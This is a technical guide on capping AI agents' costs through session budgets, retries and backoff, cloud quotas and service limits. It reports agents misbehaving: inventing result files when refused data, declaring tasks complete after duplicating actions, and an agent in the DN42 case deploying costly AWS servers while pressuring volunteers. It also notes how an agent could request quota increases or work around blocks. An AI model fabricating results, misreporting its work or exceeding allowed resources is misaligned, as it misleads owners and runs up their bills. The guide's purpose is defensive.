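Anthropic's session budgets, which Avilla demonstrated in July 2026, pause a session when it reaches its cap. The developer sets the budget in whole cents when creating the session, so "50" means 50 cents. The platform checks the cap only between model requests, so a session can end slightly above it. Agents in the same session share its budget, but each can have one last request in progress when they reach the cap.

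Avilla gave a research agent a deliberately low cap of 10 cents and asked it for a survey of companies that sell software-monitoring tools. The session stopped at 12 cents, after 14 seconds and eleven tool calls, before the agent had written any text. Ten of the calls were web searches, which cost a cent each. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed without further instructions and finished the survey at $1.83.

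According to Anthropic, a paused session keeps its history and files. It still accepts the results of tool calls already under way, so in the fee example it could record that the last ten changes succeeded. But it rejects new messages, so the owner can't ask the agent for a summary. The owner has to raise the cap first, which also restarts the interrupted work.

The owner can raise or lower the cap repeatedly, as long as the new amount is above what the session has already spent. However, the owner can't add a budget to a session that started without one, or restore a budget after removing it. A developer who isn't sure what a session will cost can therefore start with a very high cap, say $1,000, and lower it later. Raising the cap is a better way to let a paused session finish than removing it, because after removal no session budget would stop the agent if it later got stuck in a loop.

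Each budget covers only one session. A deployment can start sessions on a schedule, and it copies its budget to each one. A deployment with a $20 budget that starts a session every hour can therefore spend about $480 a day.

### What unfinished runs deliver

Some jobs keep most of their value when a cap interrupts them. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), seven of ten runs with a full history hit a limit of 24 turns, but the ten runs still completed 83% of their work on average. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested whatever code an agent had written when it reached its time or step limit, and some of that code passed. Of the 1,749 attempts, 2.4% reached a limit and failed.

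An interruption does more harm when the agent produces a single answer or file at the end. In *Agent in a Bottle*, 21 of 60 runs hit their token budget, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one run, a summary of the model's reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". The model then launched a script that made thousands of paid calls and soon used up the budget.

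*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four models up to 40 messages per run to answer questions about medical treatments, and hid the published review that answered each question. In 43 of 160 runs, the agent reached the cap without submitting an answer, and one model did so in half of its runs. The submitted answers were of similar quality across models, with average scores between 0.56 and 0.64 out of 1. With unfinished runs included, the averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. Much of the difference between the models therefore came from whether they stopped searching in time.

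Forcing an answer can recover some of this loss. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. When allowed to continue, it answered only one of these questions and otherwise kept searching until its eight actions ran out. When the host instead removed every option except answering at that point, the model got 114 of the 284 right. Forced answers can come from the model's memory and may be out of date, so they should separate what the agent found from what it assumed.

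An agent's latest version of its work may be worse than an earlier one. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), 19 of 400 coding runs ended with a worse result than they had reached earlier, although no run came close to its limits. A cap that stops an agent in the middle of an edit could make this more common. For code, the host can save each version that passes more tests than the last and return the best one when the run stops.

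### The finishing reserve

A finishing reserve is money the agent may spend only to save its work, report on it and leave things consistent. In the fee example, that takes four calls: one to e-mail the ten customers whose fees have just changed, one to compare the database with the mail server's log, one to save a list of the remaining customers, and one to write the report. If the owner allows for each step failing once, that makes eight calls, or 40 cents.

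The last call for new work can also cost more than usual and eat into the reserve. Suppose a call could cost at most 41 cents, as in the earlier Opus example. Then

finishing reserve = largest cost of one call + finishing calls × usual cost

which is 41 + 8 × 5 = 81 cents. The host stops new work once spending reaches $5.19. This happens after 104 calls, when 520 customers have new fees and 510 have e-mails. The agent sends the other ten e-mails, completes the remaining steps and ends at $5.40. It has reached 80 fewer customers than before, but everyone with a new fee knows about it. To reach 600 customers as well, the owner would need a cap of $6.81.

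A host that reserves the maximum price before every call has to stop new work sooner, at about $4.83, because it must also reserve 41 cents for the last finishing call.

The owner can shrink the reserve by changing how the work is done. The host can save the list of finished customers from its own log without a model call. If a single tool call both changes a customer's fee and sends the e-mail, a stop between calls won't leave any customer with only one of the two done.

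The host may need to reserve e-mails as well as money. If the company also limits the agent to 590 e-mails a day, a dollar reserve won't let it send the last ten. The host should refuse a fee change unless the remaining allowance covers the e-mails it requires. It should also block further fee changes during the finishing steps, because the agent could otherwise use up the reserve on them.

Researchers have built similar reserves for agents that answer questions. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a host that requires an answer when the agent's remaining share of tokens falls below a threshold and it has not yet given one. The method in *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) sets aside room, before the first call, for the final request and the model's reply. When the model reaches the limit, it must answer without tools, and the host checks that answer as strictly as any other. *AdaTurn*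 (2026) trains the model itself to give a final answer when its next tool call would exceed the budget.

*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) instead excludes the closing step from its 20-round cap. This is simpler because the agent can use all 20 rounds for research and still deliver a result. But the owner also pays for the closing step, so it needs its own cap.

### Who raises the cap, and by how much

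Products differ in how easily someone can continue past a cap. Docker's software ends the run and shows which limit stopped it and how much the run had used. It doesn't offer to continue, so the owner has to edit the configuration to allow more. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a softer cap, at which the Copilot agent asks the user for a decision before the next model call. Anthropic says that in team channels, Claude tells the person who made the request that it couldn't finish, and that person can ask an administrator for a higher limit.

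I think whoever is responsible for the money and for the effects on other people should decide whether to raise the cap. The person waiting for the result has a reason to approve any amount, especially if another department pays.

In the fee example, that person needs to see that the run has spent $6, changed 600 fees and sent 590 e-mails, with the last two figures taken from the database and the mail log. One call would send the ten missing e-mails and 80 more would deal with the other 400 customers, at a total cost of $4.05. Adding that and the 81-cent reserve to the $6 already spent gives a new cap of $10.86.

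This estimate is reliable because the host can count the customers who are left. An agent's own forecast is less reliable. When Lin and colleagues asked models how much more budget a software repair would need, their ranges contained the true amount only 7% to 44% of the time, even on runs that succeeded.

The approver should also look at recent progress. In the example, the last dollar changed about 100 fees, so another dollar will probably do the same. If it had changed only two, the agent would probably be stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents obstacles they couldn't remove. In 98.6% of runs the agents gathered enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, yet 33.5% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In the tests with a broken search tool, Zhang and colleagues doubled the stated budget for several small models. The models made about twice as many calls to the tool but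 got no more answers right.

A higher cap helps when the agent is still making progress. Gumus reran three models on 24 questions with a cap of 80 messages instead of 40. Two of them improved by about 0.29 points out of 1, while the third gained 0.07, which could be chance. Of the 42 runs that had hit the old cap, 20 finished with more than 40 messages when rerun, seven hit the new cap, and 15 finished within the original 40. If the research changes nothing outside the run, the owner can therefore retry under the same cap before paying for a higher one. Restarting the fee changes, however, would charge customers twice.

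With automatic refills, nobody has to decide whether an agent should continue when it reaches a cap. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for coding sessions from a prepaid wallet that charged a card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. At dinner, Jenkins checked a dashboard and found that one weekend's work had cost $1,000. Many of the company's employees needed approval to continue once they reached a limit, but Jenkins had no limit.

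With unlimited refills, the loss from a stuck agent is

loss = spending per hour × hours until someone notices

which is the same as with no cap. The size of each refill affects only how often the card is charged. Anthropic can notify a supervising program when a session reaches its budget, and a developer could write that program to add $6 every time. An agent stuck in a loop at $6 an hour would then cost $144 a day. If the program may add $6 only once, the real cap is $12, and the owner should judge whether $12 is acceptable.

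A manager who approves every request has much the same effect. If each approval takes ten minutes, the cap only delays each $6 of waste by ten minutes. To prevent this, the company can allow one increase per run, based on the remaining work, and leave the default cap unchanged for other runs. If the fee agent then reached $10.86 without finishing, the estimate would have been wrong, and someone should find out why before approving more.

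## Rate limits, retries and backoff

The companies that run an agent's model and tools set their own limits, and can refuse its requests long before it reaches its owner's cap. Most of these limits reset within seconds or minutes, so the host usually only has to wait and try again. But retrying badly can multiply the traffic or result in paying twice for the same purchase.

### What providers limit

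For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. The Scale tier allows 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. These limits do little to limit spending. A Start customer running at full speed and paying ordinary prices would spend $16 a minute and reach the tier's $500 monthly spend cap in 31 minutes.

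Text read from the cache doesn't count towards Anthropic's input limit. In the earlier example of a run whose history grows by 1,500 tokens a step, the 100th call contains about 150,000 input tokens. The Start limit allows 13 such calls a minute without caching and about 1,300 with it. But the caches expire during a ten-minute outage. If 100 of these agents then resume together, they have to write 15 million tokens to the cache again, which takes about seven minutes at the Start limit and costs about $75.

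OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute and per day, for each organisation and project. In its example, an account limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach the request limit with 20 tiny requests. OpenAI counts each request as its estimated size or its maximum output, whichever is larger, so three calls that each permit 50,000 output tokens would use up the token limit even if the replies were short. Anthropic counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any of the output limit.

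Both companies may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, and both restrict sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, it takes about an hour and a half to reach 10 million. An agent that starts a hundred sub-agents at once can therefore have requests refused even when it is well within its per-minute limits.

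Subscriptions to coding agents can have longer allowances, such as the weekly quota that a looping Codex agent used up overnight.

### Reading a refusal

A client that exceeds a rate limit receives the HTTP status code 429, often with a Retry-After value that gives the number of seconds to wait. Providers also return 429 for limits that a short wait won't lift. The table combines Anthropic's rules with those in OpenAI's developer guide and *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

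| Response | Cause | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| 429 with Retry-After | Usually too many requests or tokens | Wait at least that long, then retry |
| 429 with the code "slow_down" (OpenAI) | Traffic rose too quickly | Wait, then build up gradually |
| 503 with the code "server_is_overloaded" (OpenAI) | The model is overloaded | Retry after growing delays |
| 429 with the code "enforced_spend_limit_reached" (Anthropic) | The account reached its monthly spend cap | Stop until next month or a higher cap |
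| 429 with the code "credit_balance_exhausted" (OpenAI) | The prepaid credit is gone | Stop until someone adds credit |
| 400 with a message about "specified API usage limits" (Anthropic) | The customer's own spend limit | Stop until the limit resets or someone raises it |

A host that retried every 429 error at random intervals of up to a minute would send about 2,900 useless requests a day once its account had reached the monthly cap.

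*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that when a rate limit comes with a stated wait of a minute or less, the host should wait and tell the user how long. If the wait is longer, the host should switch to another model or stop, so that the user isn't left watching an agent that appears to be working. The host should never retry when a daily or weekly allowance has run out. Switching lets the work continue, but the new model has no cached copy of the conversation, so the owner pays the full input price for the whole history.

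### Backoff and jitter

If the server gives no waiting time, the host has to choose one. Under exponential backoff, the longest possible wait doubles after each failure, up to a maximum. Jitter makes the actual wait random:

wait before retry n = a random time between 0 and min(maximum, b × 2ⁿ)

Here n starts at 0 and b is the base wait. With a base of one second and a maximum of 60, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60 seconds. On average, each wait is half its longest possible value.

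Jitter matters most when many agents fail together. Suppose an outage interrupts 100 agents, after which the service accepts ten requests a second. Each agent waits ten seconds before its first retry and doubles the wait after each refusal, up to 60 seconds. Without jitter, all 100 agents retry at the same time. The service accepts ten and refuses 90, which all retry 20 seconds later. The last ten agents succeed on their tenth retry, after about eight minutes and 550 requests in all.

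Jitter spreads the first retries over ten seconds, or about ten a second. Some seconds are busier than others by chance, so the service refuses about 12 agents, which spread their next attempts over 20 seconds. Nearly all the agents are working again within half a minute, after about 115 requests. tianpan.co's *the thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026) reports that backoff without jitter did so badly in Amazon's own simulations that it had to be left off the comparison charts. The post recommends randomising first attempts too, for example when a scheduler releases 500 jobs at the top of the minute.

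The backoff formula can produce a wait close to zero, according to Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*. When the server gives a Retry-After time, the host should therefore wait that long plus the random time. Retrying earlier wastes the attempt and can prolong the problem. OpenAI, for example, counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit.

Backoff can't fix a lasting shortage. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that backoff helps with long overloads only if waiting reduces the total work. An agent that is waiting for its model sends nothing else, so backoff slows it down. But a host that starts a new agent for every customer e-mail keeps adding work while the existing agents wait. If those agents need 12 million tokens a minute and the limit is 10 million, the backlog grows by 2 million a minute until the owner starts fewer runs or gets a higher limit.

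### How retries multiply

Several layers of software may each retry the same failure. Suppose an agent calls a booking service that is down. The network library tries four times, then reports failure to the tool's own code, which calls the library again, up to four times. The model sees the tool fail and makes up to four calls of its own. The service then receives

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the same figure for three layers of ordinary software. It also shows how retries can keep an overload going. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and refuses 100. A second later, clients retry those 100 on top of 10,100 new requests, so the server refuses 200, then 300 the second after that.

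Extra layers of retries add little reliability. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, four attempts will all fail only once in 10,000 cases. If the service is down for an hour, 64 quick attempts will all fail, as four would.

The best remedy is to retry in only one layer. OpenAI's software libraries already retry some errors, so OpenAI tells developers who write their own retry code to switch off the built-in retries or count them. The host is usually the best place for retries because it has access to the run's budget and every tool call. It should limit both the number of attempts and the total time, since five attempts with one-minute waits could take longer than the user is willing to wait. Google also suggests a retry budget for a whole program, such as 60 retries a minute. Once the program has used them, it returns further failures to the caller without retrying.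 Some calls will then fail that another retry would have saved, but the limit prevents a widespread fault from causing a flood of retries.

The model can still call the tool again after the host stops retrying. A circuit breaker limits these calls by having the host refuse all calls to the booking service for a minute after, say, four failures in a row. The host then lets one call through as a test and resumes normal traffic if it succeeds. In the example, the service receives four requests in the first minute instead of 64. A breaker can also block calls that would have worked, so each tool should have its own.

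### Retrying a purchase

A request refused by a rate limit is safe to repeat, because the service refused it before doing anything. But if a purchase request times out, the purchase may already have gone through. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the host creates for the purchase and sends with every attempt. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of charging again.

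*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing, e-mail and ticketing. In one part of the study, a software layer beneath the model automatically retried requests that met timeouts, server errors or rate limits. The share of runs that did everything required exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer repeated actions that had already succeeded.

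Checking before a retry helps only if the first request has finished. When it was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They typically looked for the result, found nothing and tried again. Waiting longer before trying again helped. But in a test where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

Identifiers worked much better, reducing the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without an identifier or invented a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

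Models can also retry with the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the correct key for a timed-out request alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The host can avoid the problem by creating and storing the key itself, so the model never handles it.

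If a service doesn't accept identifiers, a person should check with the seller before the agent repeats an expensive purchase.

### What agents do when they hit a limit

A model's next step after an error depends heavily on the wording of the error message, whereas ordinary software follows its retry rules regardless. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines messages sent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The study tested five recent OpenAI models on 24 rate-limit scenarios. The models recovered in 6% of trials when the message was "Wait before retrying", and in 88% when it instructed them to wait a few seconds and named the tool to call again.

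A likely reason is that a model can't wait unless the host gives it a way to. It can reply that it will wait, but a reply without a tool call ends the run. The clearer message led to longer trials, averaging 5,409 tokens instead of 3,098, but each recovery took about 6,000 tokens instead of about 52,000.

More detailed rate-limit messages don't always help an agent finish its task. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), GPT-4o mini completed a task after a neutral message but failed after a more detailed one in 20 cases, all involving rate limits of one or five seconds. The detailed message listed the unfinished steps and the retry time, but it also included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. In all 20 cases, the model made no further tool calls and attributed the failure to the rate limit. That instruction may have caused the failures, though the test didn't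 isolate its effect.

Where an error message appears also affects how a model responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models on temporary errors that only required repeating the call. When the error appeared in the ordinary tool result, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the software moved the error into a separate note, those five nearly always repeated the call. But removing the failed call from the history could make a model ignore a permanent error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases with the ordinary result, but in only 2% with the failed call removed. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it raised this to 100%.

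Other agents retry with slightly different requests. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put one fault, such as a timeout or a missing tool, into each of several hundred multi-step tasks. After the fault, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22% of trials, but they rarely repeated the exact request. A host that blocks only identical calls would miss most of these repeats, so it should count failures per tool.

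Kraishan also found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A tool that has reached its limit should therefore return an error, never an empty list or an old result. An agent that receives an empty list of flights may tell the user that no flights are available.

An agent may also invent data it couldn't obtain. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent needed data from a service that refused it access. It wrote a file of made-up results in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. The agent in this test lacked permission, but an agent that has used up its daily allowance is in the same position, since retrying won't help. The agent's own report is a poor safeguard. In Li's tests, agents declared the task complete in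 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### What belongs in code

The host should handle short rate limits without involving the model. The test software in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries rate-limited requests with exponential backoff and returns other errors, such as wrong arguments, to the model. A retry by the host uses no model tokens, while a retry by the model resends the whole history, which costs about 4 cents on the 100th call of the earlier example.

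Hiding brief failures from the model should also improve the agent's work. When *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected 10% of tool calls at random, agents did noticeably worse at every level of difficulty, and they did worse still at 30%. If the host had tried each call up to four times, failures would have reached the model on only 0.01% of calls at the 10% rate and 0.8% at the 30% rate. Real failures tend to cluster, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

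| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a refusal is temporary | Code | The status and error code usually settle it |
| How long to wait and how often to retry | Code | The model can't keep time and may ignore a limit on attempts |
| Which identifier a purchase carries | Code | It must stay the same on every attempt |
| Whether to use a more expensive model or service | Code, under the owner's rules | The choice affects the budget |
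| How to correct a wrong argument | Model | The answer depends on the task |
| Which permitted source to try instead | Model | It has to judge whether the source answers the question |
| What to do while a tool is unavailable | Model | Other parts of the task may not need it |

The host should tell the model about a limit when the wait is long enough to change the plan. The message should include what is unavailable, until when, and what the agent can do in the meantime. For example, "Flight search is unavailable until 14:05. Continue with the hotels, and list the flights as unfinished." If the model calls flight search before then, the circuit breaker blocks the call. If no other work remains, the host can save the run and resume it at 14:05, without paying for model calls in between.

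## Quotas on computing and cloud resources

A rate limit restricts the number of requests, but a single request can start a program that fills a disk, or rent a server that runs for a month. So agents that run code or build cloud infrastructure also need limits on the resources they use.

### Limits inside a container

A container shares processors, memory and disk with everything else running on the same machine. The operating system can limit how much of each the container uses, but Docker sets no processor or memory limit by default. The effect of reaching a limit depends on the resource.

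| Limit | What happens when the code reaches it | What the agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the processors | The system makes the code wait | Slower work and no error |
| Total processor time | The system ends the process | A message about processor time |
| Memory | The system kills a process in the container | Often just the word "Killed" |
| Number of processes | The system refuses to start another | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
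| Disk space | The code can't write any more data | "No space left on device" |
| Network | Traffic slows down, or a firewall blocks it | A slow download or a timeout |
| Wall-clock time | The host kills the command or the whole container | Whatever message the host returns |

A container limited to two processors typically gets 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds of real time. Four busy threads use that up in 50 milliseconds and wait for the other 50, so they run at half speed. This slowdown loses no work, but it could push a test suite that normally takes ten minutes past a 15-minute wall-clock limit. A limit on total processor time soon stops an endless calculation, but a program waiting for a reply that never comes uses almost no processor time, so only the wall-clock limit stops it.

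Some of these messages can lead an agent to retry uselessly. An agent that sees "Killed" may run the same command again and run out of memory at the same point. One that sees "Resource temporarily unavailable" may wait, which won't help if its own background programs have used up the process limit. The host can return a clearer message, such as "The tests exceeded the 4 GB memory limit. Run fewer at once."

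A full disk can leave a file half-written. If an agent's container has no disk limit, that agent can also fill the disk it shares with others. When a wall-clock limit runs out, killing only the command can leave its background programs running, while killing the whole container loses any files the agent hasn't saved elsewhere.

If the owner rents the machine by the hour, only the wall-clock limit directly affects the bill. Of these limits, only a firewall restricts what the agent asks other services to do. An agent running in a container with two processors can still order a server with 48 if it has cloud credentials.

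### Refusing a request before it costs anything

Two controls on a cloud account can block that order. One is a service quota, which caps how much of a resource the account can hold. AWS measures ordinary servers in virtual processors (vCPUs) and applies the quota separately in each region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. With a quota of 32 vCPUs, an order for a 48-vCPU server fails, and so does an order for a one-vCPU server when 32 are already running.

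The quota also puts a ceiling on the cost of servers:

highest server cost = vCPU quota × price per vCPU-hour × hours × regions

Cloud Mercato's *m8g.12xlarge by Amazon Web Services* lists a 48-vCPU server in Ohio at $2.15 an hour, or about 4.5 cents per vCPU. At that price, a quota of 32 vCPUs per region limits spending to about $34 a day in one region, but an agent that can use 17 regions could spend $585 a day. The quota limits how many vCPUs run at once but not for how long, so even in one region the servers would cost about $1,030 over 30 days. The maximum is also higher for servers that cost more per vCPU.

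The second control is an organisation policy, a rule that a company's main account imposes on the accounts below it. AWS calls this a service control policy. A policy can block large servers and every region but one. Even an agent with full administrator rights in its own account can't remove a policy set above it. AWS doesn't apply these policies to the main account, so an agent should never hold credentials for that account.

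A policy can also restrict which models an account can use. In the stolen-key case that InfoQ covers, a three-person agency had built a chatbot on Claude Haiku and expected to pay less than $100. AWS had enabled all its models by default, and the attackers ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude. A policy that allowed only Haiku would have blocked the more expensive models, but it wouldn't have limited the number of calls to Haiku.

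Policies and quotas work best together, because a ban on large servers still lets an agent start a hundred small ones. Both can also block legitimate work, such as a calculation that needs a server with a lot of memory, so someone has to be able to grant exceptions.

InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work, so that the owner can set strict rules without affecting anything else. The account can also have an end date, for example after three days, when a program with its own credentials deletes everything in it. The owner can then lend the empty account to another agent. In a shared account, each resource can instead have a label with an expiry time. The cleanup program will miss anything without a label, so a policy should block the creation of unlabelled resources where the cloud service allows it. Automatic deletion doesn't prevent spending, but it limits how long a mistake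 costs money. It can also destroy results that nobody has copied elsewhere.

| Control | When it acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy | At the request, before any charge | The number of permitted resources |
| Service quota | At the request, before any charge | Running time, and resources with no quota |
| Alert when a server starts | Within minutes | Everything until someone responds |
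| Automatic deletion | At a set age | Charges up to that age |
| Budget that blocks new resources | After the billing data arrives | Everything spent in the meantime, and whatever is already running |

Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells agent controls, argues that neither quotas nor policies can track how much a particular run has already spent. That is a fair reason to keep a cap on each run, though Waxell's budget rule counts model charges but not the cloud bill.

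Pydantic's *Ten agents, ten clouds, one answer* points out that every experiment an agent makes in a real cloud account adds to the bill. Developers can avoid some of these charges by having the agent run its early experiments in an emulator such as LocalStack, which imitates many AWS services on the developer's own computer. The imitation isn't exact, so the final version still needs a test in a real account.

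### The agent that tried to scan DN42

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to join DN42, a private network on which hobbyists practise running the internet's routing systems. On May 9, 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request on the network's code site. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network, and asked an administrator to register it because its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories. It aimed to finish by the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed the agent to the registration guide, closed the request and told it to ask its owner for permission to write code.

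The agent got permission and submitted its registration with a plan for the scan. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), which retells Lan Tian's post, the plan was to scan a whole range of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. The agent had chosen five AWS m8g.12xlarge servers with 48 vCPUs each, load balancers to spread traffic between servers, and small programs that run on demand. Each server has 192 GB of memory and a 22.5-gigabit connection, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8g Instances*.

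The agent called this plan "unobtrusive", although many participants had connections of between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second. The scan was also impossible. A participant estimated that covering a single block of 2⁶⁴ addresses would take about a thousand years, and the range contains 2⁵⁶ such blocks. The agent kept reminding the volunteers that its servers were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour". Once participants saw what it intended, they set out to waste its tokens and AWS resources, for example by asking it to work out how long the scan would take.

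After about a day, the operator stopped the agent, complaining of high costs and many charges on a credit card. About an hour later, an e-mail to DN42's mailing list listed the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in cryptocurrency. The participants refused. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator said the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, a file that lists cloud resources for AWS to create. Each deployment had created another copy of every resource listed.

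The bill, the reduction and this explanation are known only from the operator, and the five servers only from the agent's messages. Kelly adds that outsiders can't easily check those messages, because the code site requires a sign-in and the public archive doesn't contain the e-mail. One participant suspected a scam on the first day, and the later request for donations is a reason not to dismiss that suspicion.

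### What the five servers cost

At the Ohio price, five m8g.12xlarge servers cost $10.75 an hour, or $258 a day, which is 4% of the original bill and 14% of the reduced one. The region is unknown, though participants guessed Singapore, and prices in Asia can be higher. Holori's *m8g.xlarge* lists a server with a twelfth as many vCPUs at about 25 cents an hour in Hong Kong. At that rate per vCPU, the five servers would cost about $355 a day, or 5% of the original bill. The servers in the agent's plan therefore account for very little of the cost.

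Duplicates could explain the rest only if there were many of them. At the Ohio price, about 127 servers, or 25 copies of the plan, would have had to run for the whole day. One participant mentioned "30 aws servers", probably not as an exact count. Thirty would have cost about $1,550, less than a quarter of the bill.

Outbound traffic might account for some of the difference. AWS has long charged about 9 cents a gigabyte for data sent from its US regions to the internet. At that price, a steady gigabit per second costs about $970 a day, and the five servers could have sent many times as much. But in Kelly's account, the operator mentioned only servers, load balancers and on-demand programs, and there is no evidence that the agent ever ran its scan at full speed.

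A quota of 240 vCPUs, just enough for the original five servers, would have blocked every duplicate in that region and kept the server charges at $258 a day. A quota of 32 would have blocked even the first server. Neither quota would have applied to traffic, load balancers or on-demand programs. Blocking a server could still have prevented some of those charges, because CloudFormation normally undoes a new deployment when one part fails. The agent could have got around this by removing the servers from its template and deploying the rest.

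An alert when the first large server started would also have helped, because someone who responded within ten minutes could have deleted all five after only about $2 in charges. Kelly notes that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set any alerts.

After stopping the agent, the operator promised to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The scanning limit would protect the volunteers' connections and keep traffic charges to about $97 a day. The restricted key could stop the agent from starting more servers, which the scanning limit wouldn't do. InfoQ reports community estimates that a $5-a-month server could have handled the work, so a key that allowed one small server would have been enough.

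### Who may raise a quota

Quotas also restrict businesses that are growing normally, so cloud providers let customers request increases, often through an API. An agent whose credentials allow such requests can file one when it hits the limit. Attackers with stolen keys can do the same to get more servers and mine more cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

If the provider automatically approves requests to raise a quota, the quota only delays the spending. Suppose it starts at 32 vCPUs and each approval doubles it. Three approvals raise it to 256, enough for all five servers in the DN42 plan. The provider may check its own capacity and the customer's payment history, but it has no way to know whether the owner wants the agent to have more machines.

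An agent can help manage quotas without controlling them. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes one that forecasts when a company will run out of each resource and recommends cleaning up, adding an alarm, requesting an increase or asking a person. Alarms and increases go to staff as proposed changes to the company's configuration files. The only change the agent can make through AWS itself is to request an increase, which requires approval and is subject to a hard cap that protects the owner even if a tired employee approves every request.

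For most other agents, an organisation policy should block quota requests, and a person should file them from a different account. The same should apply to support tickets, since an agent might ask for an increase there instead. Someone should also record the end date of any temporary increase. If a company raises its quota to 500 vCPUs for a product launch and forgets to lower it, an agent that malfunctions later can use all 500.

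### Costs that continue after the agent stops

Servers that an agent has started keep running after the agent stops, even if its key has expired. If the DN42 operator had let the AWS key expire without deleting the five servers, they would have continued to cost $258 a day, or $7,740 over 30 days, and the agent would have been unable to delete them.

Switching a server off stops its hourly charge, but the owner still pays for its disks. A common AWS price in the US is about 8 cents per gigabyte a month, so ten forgotten 500 GB disks cost $400 a month. Even deleting a server can leave behind disks, backups, reserved internet addresses and load balancers. The Chief I/O's *10 AWS Billing Horror Stories (Painfully Real)* includes a bill of about $90,000 for ordinary resources that an engineer's company had assumed were idle.

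*AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) contains a prompt for an agent that looks for idle and unlabelled resources and writes commands to remove them. A person should check those commands, because a disk that looks unused may hold the only copy of some data. In a sample prompt for an agent that deploys infrastructure, AWS asks for development resources to switch off automatically between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. That would halve the total hourly charges for servers that otherwise run all day. But the agent may not follow the prompt, so the owner should check that it has set up the switch-off.

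A more reliable method is for the host to log every resource the agent creates and, when the run ends, delete all of them except those the owner has listed to keep. The cleanup has to run outside the agent, because the agent may have crashed or reached its cap. The log won't include resources that other cloud services create on the agent's behalf, such as extra servers that start when traffic rises. If the run has its own account, the cleanup program can delete those too, because everything in the account belongs to that run.

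Deleting a server doesn't recover money already paid for a long-term commitment. Cloud Mercato lists three years of one m8g.12xlarge server at $22,351 paid in advance, about 60% less than the hourly price over the same period. An agent told to cut costs could reasonably choose that offer for a project that ends next month, so an organisation policy should block agents from buying such commitments.

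## Limits set by the services an agent acts on

E-mail services, code hosts, social networks and card issuers, like cloud providers, count what each account does and refuse requests above their own limits. These limits still apply when the owner's caps fail, for example when an agent finds a mailbox password and sends messages from its own script, where the agent's host doesn't count them.

### A day of e-mail

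Google Workspace is the business version of Gmail and Google's office software. Google limits how much each paid user account can do in any 24-hour period.

| What Google counts | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 |
| Recipients, counting repeats | 10,000 |
| Recipients outside the company, counting repeats | 3,000 |
| Different recipients | 3,000 |
| Different recipients outside the company | 2,000 |

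Limiting the number of messages an agent can send does little to protect outsiders. A program can address one Gmail message to 500 people, so an agent can reach 2,000 outsiders with four messages. An owner's cap of ten messages a day would not prevent this.

The limits would also not prevent the mistake in the fee example, where an agent starts again from the top of its list. If it e-mailed all 1,000 customers twice, it would send 2,000 messages, which is the most that Google allows.

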